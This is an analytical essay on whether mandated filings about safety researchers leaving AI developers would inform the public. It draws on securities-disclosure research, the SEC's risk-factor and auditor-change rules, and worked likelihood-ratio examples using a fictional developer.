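$$q^* = \frac{pL}{F} = \frac{\$500{,}000}{\$5\text{ million}} = 10\%$$

A regulator that investigated one filing in twenty and caught every evasion would create only a 5% chance of punishment. A higher penalty could work instead, but at a 1% chance of punishment it would have to exceed $50 million to deter vagueness. If an exit rule borrowed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the developer would gain by being vague as long as its chance of punishment was below 50%.

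The 10% figure depends entirely on assumptions about the specific sentence, which are open to doubt. In Nelson and Pritchard's data, the median company had an estimated 0.7% chance of facing a securities class action in a given year, for all its statements combined. The average for the riskiest tenth of companies was 13%. A 5% chance from a single sentence is therefore high for an ordinary company, though perhaps not for an AI developer that already has many opponents. If the chance were 0.4%, the honest, specific sentence would have an expected cost of $40,000 and be the cheaper choice.

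Candor may also benefit the developer, for example by making it easier to recruit researchers who want to know how it handles disagreements. In the original example, that benefit would have to exceed $450,000 per departure, which it might for a developer that had built its reputation on safety. But the person drafting the sentence is usually a lawyer, who would be blamed for a lawsuit but get little credit if candor helped with recruiting.

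### Extra costs when the filing is about a person

Unlike a risk factor about supply chains, an exit filing describes a named employee who could sue, and several kinds of law make a specific description legally riskier for the filer.

Defamation is the obvious risk of specific wording. If the developer says it dismissed Dr. Ortiz for sharing confidential test results, it may damage her career, and she can sue if she thinks the accusation is false. The developer would have to pay for a defense even if it won. American law tends to protect people from defamation claims over words that the law required them to publish, but the baseline would require a reason without prescribing the words, and a cautious lawyer might not want to test how far the protection went.

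Even a true and kind statement can invade a former employee's privacy. People leave jobs because they are ill, their marriage has ended, or a parent needs care. A developer that explained every departure except these would draw attention to them, so the simplest solution is to use the same sentence for every departure.

Trade secrets matter most in the cases the public would care about. To explain a dispute over testing, a developer may have to describe an unreleased model, its test results, or its planned launch date. An exit rule with SB 53's exceptions for trade secrets and security would let the developer lawfully omit much of what made the dispute about safety.

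An employee who leaves after a fight may sign a settlement in which she accepts money in return for dropping her claims, and each side may promise not to criticise the other. They may even agree on the sentence that the company will use. A specific exit filing could break that promise. A legislature could override such agreements, but the baseline does not address them.

These costs fall almost entirely on the specific sentence. If they added $200,000 to its expected cost, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 14% before the specific sentence became the less expensive choice. Dr. Ortiz may also prefer the vague version, either because she doesn't want her next employer to read about the quarrel or because she wants the settlement money. Investors generally want more detail in a risk factor than the company offers, and they can sue over its absence. In a departure filing, the person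 best placed to object may be satisfied with "other opportunities", and the public, who would like to know more, has no part in the negotiation.

### What this view predicts for the baseline exit filing

If the argument is right, attentive readers would make the baseline exit filing vaguer, because a candid sentence is riskier for the developer when reporters will quote it. The filings would still contain facts that carry no legal risk, such as the leaver's name, job title and last day, but the reason would be worded broadly enough to fit almost any departure. A leaver with no job to go to could contradict "other opportunities", so a careful lawyer might prefer something like "Dr. Ortiz left for a combination of personal and professional reasons". That covers a new job, a sick parent and a bitter argument about biological-weapons tests, so it would be hard to prove that the filing had left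 out the real reason.

Developers would reach this wording quickly, because lawyers can copy sentences from executive departures and a resignation usually comes with a draft announcement. The first filings might vary a little while each developer worked out its style, as low-risk companies' risk factors did in 2005. After that, the text would change mainly when something went wrong. If a regulator penalized one developer for saying "personal and professional reasons" when the person leaving had objected to a release, the others would add a clause such as "which may include differences of opinion on company matters" to every filing.

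The stock phrase would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as long as developers used it for every departure. But they would be tempted to make exceptions. If an employee is leaving to become a professor and is happy to have it announced, a specific sentence carries almost no risk for the developer and reads well. Suppose developers gave a specific, harmless reason for 30% of ordinary departures and used the stock phrase for the other 70% and for every dispute. The ratio for the stock phrase would then be 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4, and a reader who thought that one departure in ten involved a dispute would raise her estimate to about 14% when she saw the phrase. A lawyer who noticed this would advise the company to use the stock phrase even for harmless departures.

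## The view that standard wording still carries information

A stock phrase about a departure is uninformative only if the developer uses it every time. In their annual reports, companies choose which standard warnings to include and how much to write about each, and they occasionally change a sentence they have repeated for years. Some accounting and finance researchers have found that these choices reflect real differences between companies, and that investors can learn from them even when the sentences are dull.

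### Whether companies write about the risks they face

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, tested the complaint that a risk-factor section just lists everything that could go wrong. They used a program to analyze these sections in 9,076 annual reports for fiscal years 2005 to 2008, the first years of the SEC's requirement. The program counted the words in each section and how many were on a list of more than 300 risk-related terms. It sorted those terms into financial, tax, legal, other economy-wide and other company-specific risks. The average section had 4,902 words, 293 of them on the list.

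Companies with more debt, lower profits and more volatile shares wrote more about risk. A company whose share price was one standard deviation more volatile than average was estimated to use about 12% more risk words. Companies also tended to write more about the kinds of risk they faced. A company at the 75th percentile for debt gave financial risk about 4 percentage points more of its risk words than a company at the 25th, a large difference given the average share of 13%. The link was much weaker for exposure to swings in the whole stock market, where the difference between the same percentiles was less than one point.

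Boilerplate alone could produce this pattern. A lawyer will paste in the usual paragraphs about debt for a client that borrows heavily and leave them out for a client with no loans. The wording is standard, but the selection depends on the client. The same could happen with exit filings if a developer had several stock phrases and chose among them partly based on why the person left.

But investors can already read a company's debts off its balance sheet, so a good match might teach them nothing new. Campbell and colleagues therefore estimated how much each company would normally write, given its previous section and its finances, and looked at what happened when it wrote more. The estimate accounted for about 80% of the differences in the text, so these sections are largely predictable. Companies that wrote more than expected had more volatile shares over the following year, and their share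 prices tended to fall in the days around the filing. After adjusting for the added risk, the researchers also found a narrower gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, a sign that better-informed investors had lost some of their advantage.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that risk factors are informative on average. They admit that some are bad, quoting a 2009 warning from the gunmaker Remington Arms about weather and "other Acts of God". Their measure counts words about risk whether or not those words name anything specific, so it doesn't distinguish a candid section from a merely long one.

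### What counting specific items can and can't detect

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, built a measure for that purpose. They used language software to count the same seven kinds of item that Cazier and colleagues counted in their study of court rulings, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the text:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{\text{number of specific items}}{\text{total words}}$$

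The average risk-factor section scored 0.054, or about five items per hundred words. Accounting students rated a sample of sections by hand, and their ratings broadly matched the software's scores, with a correlation of 0.51.

The measure is easy to game. The uninformative sentence about Dr. Ortiz's start date and London office has four specific items in 19 words, a score of 0.21. The sentence that reveals the cut in testing has two in 37 words, or four if the software counts "six weeks" and "nine days" as times, so it scores at most 0.11. A regulator that graded exit filings this way would rate the uninformative sentence higher.

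Specificity seems to matter a little to investors. Hope and colleagues scored how specific the risk-factor sections were in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, and measured how far each share price moved, in either direction, in the three days around the filing. The average move was 4%. When the section was one standard deviation more specific, the move was larger by 0.08 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the average. To check whether the score just picked out companies whose shares always move more on filing days, they attached each company's 2006 score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factors, and found no effect.

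Two details make the result less useful for AI developers. The effect came mostly from dates and sums of money. Names of people, organizations and places had no reliable effect, and an exit filing would contain more names than sums. The effect also appeared only among companies that reported no research spending. Companies that spent more on research wrote less specifically, which Hope and colleagues attribute to fear of helping competitors.

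Their other test counts against the idea that vague text informs anyone. Since 2007 Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give optimistic, pessimistic and central estimates of a share's value in a year. An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wide range when the price is likely to end up far from the central estimate. Hope and colleagues collected 627 cases from the fifths of companies with the most and least specific text. The analysts' ranges were a reliable guide for companies with specific text but not for those with vague text. The sample is small and comes from one bank, but if standard wording had told these analysts much, they should have done better with the vague group.

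### Why a change can inform when the text does not

Suppose a fictional AI developer, Corvane, writes in its annual report, "We depend on key staff, and losing them could harm our business." A year later, it adds "including our safety researchers" after "key staff."

Both versions are boilerplate. Someone who reads only the second learns almost nothing, because other developers may have used the same words for years. Someone who reads both knows that a person at Corvane, or at its law firm, changed a sentence they could have copied. According to *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), companies typically repeat what they last reported, so changing the wording is a decision.

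The difference shows up in the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of developers have always mentioned safety researchers in this sentence, whatever was going on inside the company. Of the other 60%, one in five adds the words in a year when its safety team is in turmoil, and one in fifty adds them in a quiet year. For a reader who sees only the new sentence, the ratio is

$$\text{LR(text)} = \frac{0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.20}{0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.52}{0.412} \approx 1.3$$

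For a reader who sees that the sentence has changed, it is

$$\text{LR(change)} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.20}{0.60 \times 0.02} = 10$$

If the reader had thought one developer in ten was in turmoil, the sentence alone raises her estimate to about 12%, while the change raises it to about 53%. The developers that always used the phrase add 40 percentage points to both the numerator and the denominator of the first fraction, which obscures the signal. They don't count in the second fraction because their wording didn't change.

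The calculation assumes that quiet companies rarely change the sentence. If a court ruling led 25% of troubled developers and 15% of quiet ones to add the phrase in the same year, the ratio for a change would fall to about 1.7. A reader therefore has to know whether other companies are making the same change, as well as what this company's filing said last year.

### Evidence from changes in annual reports

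Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, tested whether added and deleted risk factors reduce investors' uncertainty about a company. They used the options market, where investors can buy protection against large swings in a share price. This protection usually costs more than the swings that follow justify. The extra cost, called the variance risk premium, grows when investors are unsure how risky the company is.

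Lyle and colleagues compared the risk factor headings in 33,797 annual reports from 2006 to 2019 with the same company's headings a year earlier. They counted a heading with no close match as added or deleted. The average company listed about 32 risk factors. On average, the fifth of companies that changed most added or deleted about 16, and the fifth that changed least added or deleted fewer than one. The researchers then matched companies in one group with companies in the other that were similar in industry, size, debt and other respects.

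Investors were less uncertain about the companies that changed more. For that group, the variance implied by option prices (a measure of the size of price swings) was typically about 51% above a statistical forecast, compared with about 58% for the other group. Change in the total number of words made no detectable difference. That fits the Corvane example, since a section can grow by hundreds of words without covering a new subject. However, the pairing can only remove differences that the researchers measured. They also counted additions and deletions together, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

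Cohen and colleagues ran a broader test on the quarterly and annual reports of US companies from 1995 to 2014. They used four measures of similarity to compare each report with the same company's report for the same period a year before. Each month they formed a hypothetical portfolio that bought the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and bet against the fifth whose reports had changed most. It earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month more than standard models of share returns would predict, or up to about 7% a year. The profits built up over the following months and didn't reverse, so the changes seem to have reflected real information about the companies. Larger changes also predicted lower earnings and more bankruptcies.

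About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and the rest tended to come before gains. Cohen and colleagues think lawsuits partly explain the imbalance, because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. Changes that mentioned the chief executive or finance chief predicted returns especially well. So did changes to the risk-factor section, for which one version of the test gave 1.88% a month. But results for separate sections varied with the method, and the researchers call them suggestive.

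Their example is Baxter, the medical company whose unchanged cautions an appeals court refused to protect in 2004. Its report for 2008 warned of possible "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pumps. The next year's report, filed in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price hardly moved. That spring, US regulators tightened their rules on infusion pumps, Baxter recalled the Colleague, and its shares fell more than 20% in about two weeks. Either warning could be read as standard legal caution, but an investor who compared them would have had two months' warning.

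Most investors apparently didn't compare reports with the previous year's. Cohen and colleagues found no price reaction to changed reports around the filing date. They used the SEC's download records to find companies whose readers often downloaded the previous year's report with the new one. For those companies, the price responded sooner and the later returns were smaller. The effect was also concentrated among companies that didn't point out comparisons with the previous year.

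### Evidence that the information has faded

Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, noticed that academics rated risk factors more highly than regulators did, and that most of the academics' evidence predated the 2008 financial crisis, so they compared market reactions before and after it. Lyle and colleagues report that the study found risk factors became less relevant to investors after the crisis. The link between what companies wrote and a standard score of their later financial weakness also loosened, possibly because companies had become more worried about lawsuits.

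This is a serious problem for Campbell and colleagues, whose sample ends with fiscal year 2008. Their results may describe only the first few years of a new requirement, when companies had little old text to copy. By 2011, Brown and Tucker had reported a similar decline in the part of the annual report where managers discuss the company's results. They found that these discussions were growing longer and more like the previous year's, and that share prices responded less to the changes.

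Cohen and colleagues reply that the information is still there and investors miss it. They too found no reaction at filing, but the returns came later and were spread fairly evenly across the two decades they studied. Lyle and colleagues, whose data are also mostly post-crisis, still found that added and deleted risk factors mattered. These findings are compatible with a decline if investors stopped learning much from the amount of risk text while changes in its subjects kept some value. That is probably the best reading of the evidence, but it supports only the fairly modest claim that readers can learn something by comparing successive filings, though usually not by reading one alone.

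### Why exit filings would be harder to compare

The studies of changes depend on long runs of similar documents. Lyle and colleagues had to discard any report that lacked a usable counterpart from the year before, and Cohen and colleagues always compared a report with an earlier one from the same season. In both studies, the subject stayed the same from one report to the next. When Baxter changed its sentence about its pumps, it was still describing the same pumps, so the most likely explanation was that its view of them had changed.

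Each exit filing covers a different person's departure, so a reader has no earlier filing on the same departure to compare it with. If Corvane writes that Dr. Ortiz left "to pursue other opportunities" and that Dr. Chen left "for personal reasons", the difference may mean only that Dr. Chen has a sick parent. A reader can still look for breaks in the developer's habits, such as a farewell without the usual line of thanks, but she needs a way to find out what a break means.

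Researchers studying annual reports could test whether standard wording carried information by comparing it with share prices, earnings and bankruptcies at thousands of companies. That test would be harder to run on filings about AI safety departures. Privately held developers have no public share price, few investors would trade on the loss of one safety researcher, and outsiders rarely learn why a researcher left.

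Small numbers make this worse. Suppose Corvane files 40 statements a year, four of them about departures that involve disputes. It leaves out the thanks after half of the disputes and 5% of the other departures, so an omission has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a dispute. In a typical year, about two omissions would follow disputes and two would follow ordinary departures. Even a reader who knew the cause of all 40 departures would have only about four omissions to work from, and a drafter who forgot the thanks once could change her conclusion.

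### A prediction for the baseline, and how to test it

On this view, readers would learn least from the baseline exit filing at first, when nobody knows how a developer normally writes. They would learn more as the developer's habits formed, even as the wording became more standard. The information would come mainly from exceptions, such as a missing compliment or a new clause, so a reporter who had read five years of one developer's filings would have an advantage over one who had read only the latest.

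That outcome is less likely for exit filings than for annual reports, for two reasons. Companies add bad news to their annual reports partly because shareholders sue when they leave it out, and nobody would have a similar claim over an omitted reason for a resignation. Exit filings would also have more attentive readers. Baxter's lawyers could change a sentence and few people would notice, but if a reporter wrote about Corvane's missing line of thanks, its lawyers would include the line next time, so the signal might last only until somebody publicized it.

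A test would need an independent account of why people left. A regulator or a university could interview former safety staff in confidence, decide which departures involved a dispute, and only then look at the filings. Five developers each filing 40 statements a year would produce 400 in two years. If one in ten involved a dispute and all five developers behaved like Corvane, about 20 of the 40 disputes would come with an unusual filing. If unusual wording had nothing to do with disputes, only about four would. That difference is large enough to show whether unusual wording is a sign of a dispute, provided enough people agree to talk. Those who signed a promise not to criticize their employer would be among the most likely to refuse, so the researchers would have to check whether refusals were more common when the filing was unusual.

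## The view that the design of the rule decides

A reader who watches for a missing line of thanks is trying to infer a fact that the rule never required the developer to state. Some scholars of regulation would change the rule instead. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examined eighteen policies in the United States and abroad, including corporate accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider that such policies often fail, and that readers often can't understand the information or have no use for it. But they think lawmakers can avoid many of these failures by working out who will use the information, and for which decision, before writing the rule.

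### Fitting information into decisions

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) had already described disclosure as a chain of events. A rule makes a company publish new information, some readers notice it, weigh it and act differently, and the company notices the change and responds. A break anywhere in the chain can leave the rule without effect. A rule can also change behavior without serving its purpose. For example, a shopper who reads a nutrition label might switch to cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, which doesn't lower her risk of heart disease.

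Fung and colleagues think the chain usually holds only when the information becomes part of how people already make decisions. Readers have to care about it, understand it, and have it in front of them when they choose. The company has to care about the readers' response and be able to act on it. A carmaker that loses sales over a poor rollover rating may need three or four years to redesign the car.

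Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept as an exception, meet all these conditions. Inspectors score each restaurant on a 100-point checklist that includes rodent droppings and handwashing. Diners see the resulting letter grade when they choose where to eat, and the manager soon sees any change in revenue.

State rules on reporting medical errors meet almost none of the conditions for effective disclosure. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year and urged public reporting of serious errors. Fung and colleagues judged the resulting state systems ineffective. It can take a long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, and few people are in the room when an error happens. Patients mostly choose a hospital on the advice of their doctor, family and friends, and many have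 little choice.

An exit filing looks more like a hospital error report than a restaurant grade. Deciding whether a dispute over safety caused Dr. Ortiz's departure takes judgment, only a few colleagues saw what happened, and the developer holds the records. It also isn't obvious how anyone would use the filing. A job candidate is unlikely to look for filings on a government website. She could use them if the developer had to attach its recent ones to every offer letter, though she may have few other employers to choose from. Fung and colleagues say that rules on labeling hazardous substances at work had little impact partly because workers had little choice about where to work.

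A regulator may be a better reader to design for, because a legislature can write the regulator's routine into the law. For example, the law could require the regulator to interview every leaver whose filing mentions an objection to a testing decision. Some later evidence favors that approach. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance*, Fung and his colleague Stephen Kosack found 66 studies of transparency in development and kept the 16 that used experimental data. They counted 11 of the 16 schemes as successful. Success was more likely where people had competing options or where officials were willing to act.

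### How often disclosure works

The successes may not be typical. In *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of their book, Fung, Graham and Weil (2009) examined eight US policies, including mortgage-lending reports, notices of plant closings and toxic-pollution reports, which they chose because researchers had already evaluated them extensively. Bubb notes that Fung, Graham and Weil rated six of the eight moderately or highly effective, and he doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure rules work. He also faults them for seldom comparing disclosure with other kinds of regulation.

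Bubb still prefers their approach over abolishing mandated disclosure, a position he calls "antidisclosurism". He wants regulators to examine the evidence for each rule, with no presumption for or against disclosure, and he expects that many existing rules would fail. One rule he thinks passes is the nutrition label. Before a 1990 law made the labels compulsory, companies typically put them on low-fat salad dressings and left them off high-fat ones. When every bottle had to carry one, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly, apparently because buyers hadn't realized that an unlabeled dressing was probably high in fat.

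The salad-dressing result suggests that a developer could stay silent about its worst departures without every reader suspecting the reason, although reporters who cover AI safety are warier than grocery shoppers. It also suggests that a rule can help by putting the same fact about every product in the same place. The baseline exit filing wouldn't do this, because each developer would choose its own words.

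### Formatting rules

Regulators rarely test a disclosure in the field before requiring it, as Bubb complains, but a change to an existing rule can serve as a rough test. In 2020 the SEC amended its risk-factor rule because the sections had grown long and generic. A company whose section runs past 15 pages must now put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. Companies must group their risks under relevant headings. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and companies that still list them must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The SEC also changed the section's subject from the "most significant" risks to "material" ones, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor.

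*SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, a study from the accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, compares the annual reports that 440 large companies filed before the change with the three that each company filed between November 2020 and May 2023.

| | Before the change | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages | about 12 | about 13 | about 13.5 | about 13.5 |
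| Average number of risk factors | just over 31 | just over 31 | just under 31.5 | just over 31.5 |
| Companies with a summary | – | 22% | 24% | 24% |

The sections grew by about an eighth and then stopped growing. Companies used an average of five headings in each of the three years, often generic ones such as "business" or "operations". In the third year, more than 75 companies put at least 20 risk factors under a single heading.

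Nearly a third of the companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading each year. Kingsley and colleagues treat this as a departure from the SEC's advice, which seems a little unfair, since the rule requires the heading from any company that discloses generic risks. The rest are more suspicious, because either they had no generic risks, which is hard to believe of so many large companies, or they left them scattered through the section, where readers can't easily skip them. The difficulty of hiring and keeping key staff was one of the most common entries under the heading.

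Swift and Colon (2024), in *A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K*, measured the text itself. They took 75 of the 100 largest listed companies and compared two annual reports from before the change with two from after it, 300 in all. They scored how hard each section was to read with the Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4 \times (\text{words per sentence} + \text{percentage of words with three or more syllables})$$

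The median risk-factor section scored about 20, well into university reading level. After the change, the sections were longer, used more negative words, and were no easier to read. Swift and Colon also checked the documents by hand and found that many companies had trimmed the section to just under 15 pages and so avoided writing a summary.

Swift and Colon had no comparison group, and their period includes the start of the pandemic. Kingsley and colleagues attribute some of the added length to new risk factors about COVID and climate, so the SEC's rule may not have caused the growth. But the rule didn't produce the shorter, clearer sections the SEC wanted. The clearest sign that companies responded to it at all is the trimming, which was a response to the number in the rule.

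The 2020 package also let companies link to an existing description of their lawsuits instead of repeating it. Using plagiarism software, Swift and Colon found that on average 77% of the text in a company's legal section matched its sections from other years. They detected no change after the SEC allowed the links.

A formatting rule for exit filings would probably have the same result. Suppose the rule required a developer to put any explanation that could apply to any leaver under the heading "General reasons". To avoid labeling its own sentence as boilerplate, the developer would more likely put "to pursue other opportunities" under the heading "Career". If statements of more than 100 words needed a summary of any safety concerns, many statements would be just under 100 words. A specific sentence about Dr. Ortiz's objection creates the same legal risk with or without a heading, so the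 lawyer's calculation would not change and the likelihood ratio of the typical statement would stay near 1.

### Letters from the regulator

The SEC publishes its staff's comment letters, so other companies can learn from them. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no letter. To measure how specific a company's risk factors were, they removed the language it shared with its industry or with companies generally, and treated the rest as specific to that company.

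Companies that had not received a letter from the SEC changed their next year's risk factors more if the SEC had questioned the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, they also included more information specific to themselves. Those that did so were then less likely to receive a letter about their new filing.

The last result seems to conflict with the evidence from Cazier and colleagues that standard wording attracts slightly fewer letters, but the two may describe different situations. In an ordinary year, SEC staff have little reason to question a section that reads like everyone else's. Once they have told the industry leader that its warnings are too vague, they may look for the same fault in its competitors, which then have a reason to fix it first.

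The evidence on companies that did receive letters is less direct. Cong, Li and colleagues, in *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, examined letters about climate change from 2021 and 2022 and found that companies improved their disclosure of climate risks in later annual reports. The effect was stronger for companies that were more exposed to climate change and for those whose shares fell further when the SEC published the letter. The study measured disclosure with a list of two-word phrases about climate, so it can show that companies wrote more about climate but not that they wrote more specifically.

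Letters from the regulator could improve exit filings more than they improve risk factors, because there are few large AI developers and they compete closely. If the regulator publicly asked Corvane whether Dr. Ortiz had objected to the shorter testing period before she resigned, lawyers at every other developer would read the letter, and those developers' next filings would probably mention whether the departing employee had raised objections. If the regulator kept its letters confidential to protect trade secrets, each developer would learn only from its own.

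Letters have two weaknesses here. First, Brown and colleagues looked only at the following year's filings, so the extra detail may fade once staff turn to another subject. Second, SEC staff can compare a company's warnings with its accounts and its competitors' warnings, while a regulator reading "personal and professional reasons" has nothing to compare it with. The regulator would need the power to see the developer's internal messages or interview the person who left. If it lacked that power, developers would learn which phrases bring a letter and avoid them.

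### Prosecutions and the 2025 proposal

A regulator can also punish bad disclosure, and one proposal for AI relies partly on this. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, recommends that the SEC treat AI as it has treated cybersecurity since 2023. That year the SEC began requiring companies to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days and to describe their management of cyber risk in the annual report. The brief calls for a matching 8-K item for AI incidents, a standing section on AI in the annual report, and guidance on what counts as material. It also urges the SEC to keep prosecuting fraud and misleading claims about AI.

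Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. A language model classified those with enough text as positive (4,952), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Most companies used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events, and they rarely mentioned safety. When companies could choose what to disclose, they mostly announced good news. A developer with the same choice would readily explain that a departing employee was becoming a professor.

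The brief's case for enforcement is weaker. It claims that in cryptocurrency and cybersecurity "improved disclosures followed real prosecutions", but it includes no measure of disclosure before and after those prosecutions. The history it recounts also suggests other explanations. The SEC had published guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011, and Strauss and colleagues say that companies adapted easily to the 2023 rule because that guidance had prepared them. The rule then gave companies a new place to report incidents and a deadline. Because the guidance, the new form and the prosecutions overlapped, any of them could have caused the improvement.

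Prosecutions would still change the break-even calculation for exit filings by raising the chance of a penalty, but they may deter lies more than vagueness. If Corvane writes that Dr. Ortiz raised no concerns, a prosecutor can use her email to prove the statement false. A statement that she left for "personal and professional reasons" is much harder to prosecute. A filing rule that relied on prosecutions alone would probably reduce false statements but make filings even less specific.

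The proposal wouldn't produce filings on departures in any case. An AI incident would qualify only if it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results, and a safety researcher's resignation seldom would. The closest entry in the suggested guidance is "impactful changes to safety guardrails", which might cover a cut in testing but not the departure that followed it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private when the brief appeared, so the SEC's reporting rules didn't apply to them. Strauss and colleagues would reach such companies by reversing parts of a 2012 law, which raised the shareholder threshold for mandatory registration from 500 to 2,000 and stopped counting employees paid in shares.

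### Countable facts instead of a story

Among Fung and colleagues' cases, toxic-pollution reporting is the best example of a disclosure that lawyers can't easily reword. US factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Environmental groups have used the figures to rank factories and let people search them by zip code. Fung and colleagues say that manufacturers cut their overall releases in response. Some factories may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic, and others only changed how they estimated the figures. But a reader can still compare a factory with its neighbor or its own past without having to interpret differences in wording.

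Scores look just as simple but are less reliable. An early study attributed a 20% fall in food-borne illness to the Los Angeles restaurant grades. According to Bubb, the legal scholar Daniel Ho found no health benefit from similar grades in San Diego and New York City. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score at later inspections.

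The two cities' grades failed in different ways. In one, nearly every kitchen got an A. Suppose 98% of clean kitchens and 93% of dirty ones did. An A would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.93, or about 1.05, and would barely help a diner tell clean kitchens from dirty ones. New York's inspectors gave a range of scores, but too erratically to identify the dirty kitchens. Bubb blames the inspections in both cities and sees a reason to fix them, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider see evidence that consistent, accurate scores are hard to achieve. The evidence allows either reading. But independent inspectors produced all these grades, whereas the developer would fill in its own exit form.

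That counts against the most obvious kind of fixed field, a list of reasons with a box beside each. Choosing between "career", "personal" and "disagreement over safety" is a judgment, like deciding whether a hospital death was an error, and "career" would soon be as common as an A in San Diego. Questions about events would be harder to inflate, because documents could prove an answer wrong. For Dr. Ortiz, the form might require:

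- her job title, start date and last day;
- the number of safety staff on her last day and a year earlier;
- whether she objected in writing to any decision about testing, releases or staffing in her last twelve months, with the date of each objection;
- whether she signed an agreement that limits what she may say about the company.

The developer would have to answer every question, including the awkward ones that companies otherwise skip. Before the 2023 cyber rule, Kingsley and colleagues found that about 40% of the 440 companies they studied said in their risk factors that they had not had a material cyber incident. More than half didn't say either way, which a compulsory yes-or-no question would have prevented. Only 47 companies described a particular incident, and about half of those didn't say how serious it was.

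The question about written objections would be the most useful one on the form. Suppose that the answer is yes for 60% of departures that involve a dispute over safety and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratios are then:

$$\text{LR(yes)} = \frac{0.60}{0.10} = 6 \qquad \text{LR(no)} = \frac{0.40}{0.90} \approx 0.44$$

A reader who thought 10% of departures involved a dispute would raise her estimate to 40% after a yes and lower it to about 5% after a no. Among 1,000 departures, 100 of them over disputes, the form would flag 150, including 60 of the disputes. The candid statements in the earlier baseline example identified only 20. The other 90 flags would be false alarms, but a regulator could interview 150 people much more easily than 1,000.

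Developers would adapt to the form as some factories adapted to the list of chemicals. Managers might ask staff to raise concerns by phone, or stop inviting written comments on release decisions. If the form then showed a yes for only 20% of departures over disputes and 8% of other departures, a yes would be 2.5 times as likely after a dispute, and would raise the reader's estimate that there had been one to about 22%. A no would barely change the estimate. This would be worse than boilerplate in one respect, because discouraging written objections could damage the developer's safety work.

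Developers would presumably also lobby for a narrow definition of safety staff. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes how politics leaves gaps in disclosure laws. Nutrition labeling left out fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, and pollution reporting left out neighborhood businesses that release some of the most dangerous toxins. Once the definition was narrow, developers would presumably give some researchers titles that fall outside it. The headcount question would reveal a sudden fall in the number of safety staff, but not one spread over several years.

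On this view, a form made up of such questions should stay informative for longer than a free-form statement if the regulator checks some of the answers and updates the questions. Fung and colleagues think that disclosure rules usually start as weak political compromises and become useless unless they improve as companies learn to evade them. A regulator could interview a sample of leavers each year to find out which questions were becoming less informative. Leavers could also check some of the answers if the law let them see the form and mark an answer as wrong, as auditors already can when a company reports their departure.

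## Whether stated reasons predict trouble: auditor changes

Auditor-change filings are a good place to test whether a stated reason tells a reader more than the fact that someone left, because the auditor has a right of reply. The four views lead to different predictions. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument extends to these filings, or if lawyers simply choose the safest words, the stated reason should add almost nothing. Researchers who find information in standard wording would expect an unusual filing to be a warning. People who stress the design of a rule would expect these filings to be more informative than most, because the SEC sets the questions, the vocabulary and the deadline, and the auditor can reply. Researchers can check these predictions against later restatements.

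An auditor is supposed to be independent, but the company it audits chooses and pays it. *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) gives an invented example. A manufacturer wants to keep the cost of a research project out of its accounts, so it plans to move the project into a new subsidiary. Its auditor insists on including the subsidiary in the accounts. The manufacturer replaces the auditor with a firm that would allow the separation, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

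Most auditor changes probably have more ordinary causes. Rietberg thought that a lower bid from another firm was the most common, and that companies could easily hide their true reasons. He also worried about auditors who give in to keep a client. The auditor stays in those cases, so there is no filing. Filings on AI safety departures would have the same gap, because they would never include a researcher who lost an argument over testing and stayed.

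### What the SEC asks, in order

Item 4.01 of Form 8-K refers companies to Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's general list of disclosure requirements. Companies differ on when the four-business-day filing period begins. For a dismissal, many count from the day the board or its audit committee acted. For a resignation, some count from the day they received it and others from the day the committee accepted it. A Thomson Reuters (2015) practice note by lawyers at Sidley Austin points out that under similar SEC guidance on directors, the period begins with the notice itself.

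The company must then say how the relationship ended. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) allows three answers: the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election, or was discharged. The law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* warns companies not to write "parted ways". The company also gives the date, says whether the board or a committee approved the decision, and reports any reservations in the auditor's last two annual reports, such as doubt that the company could stay in business.

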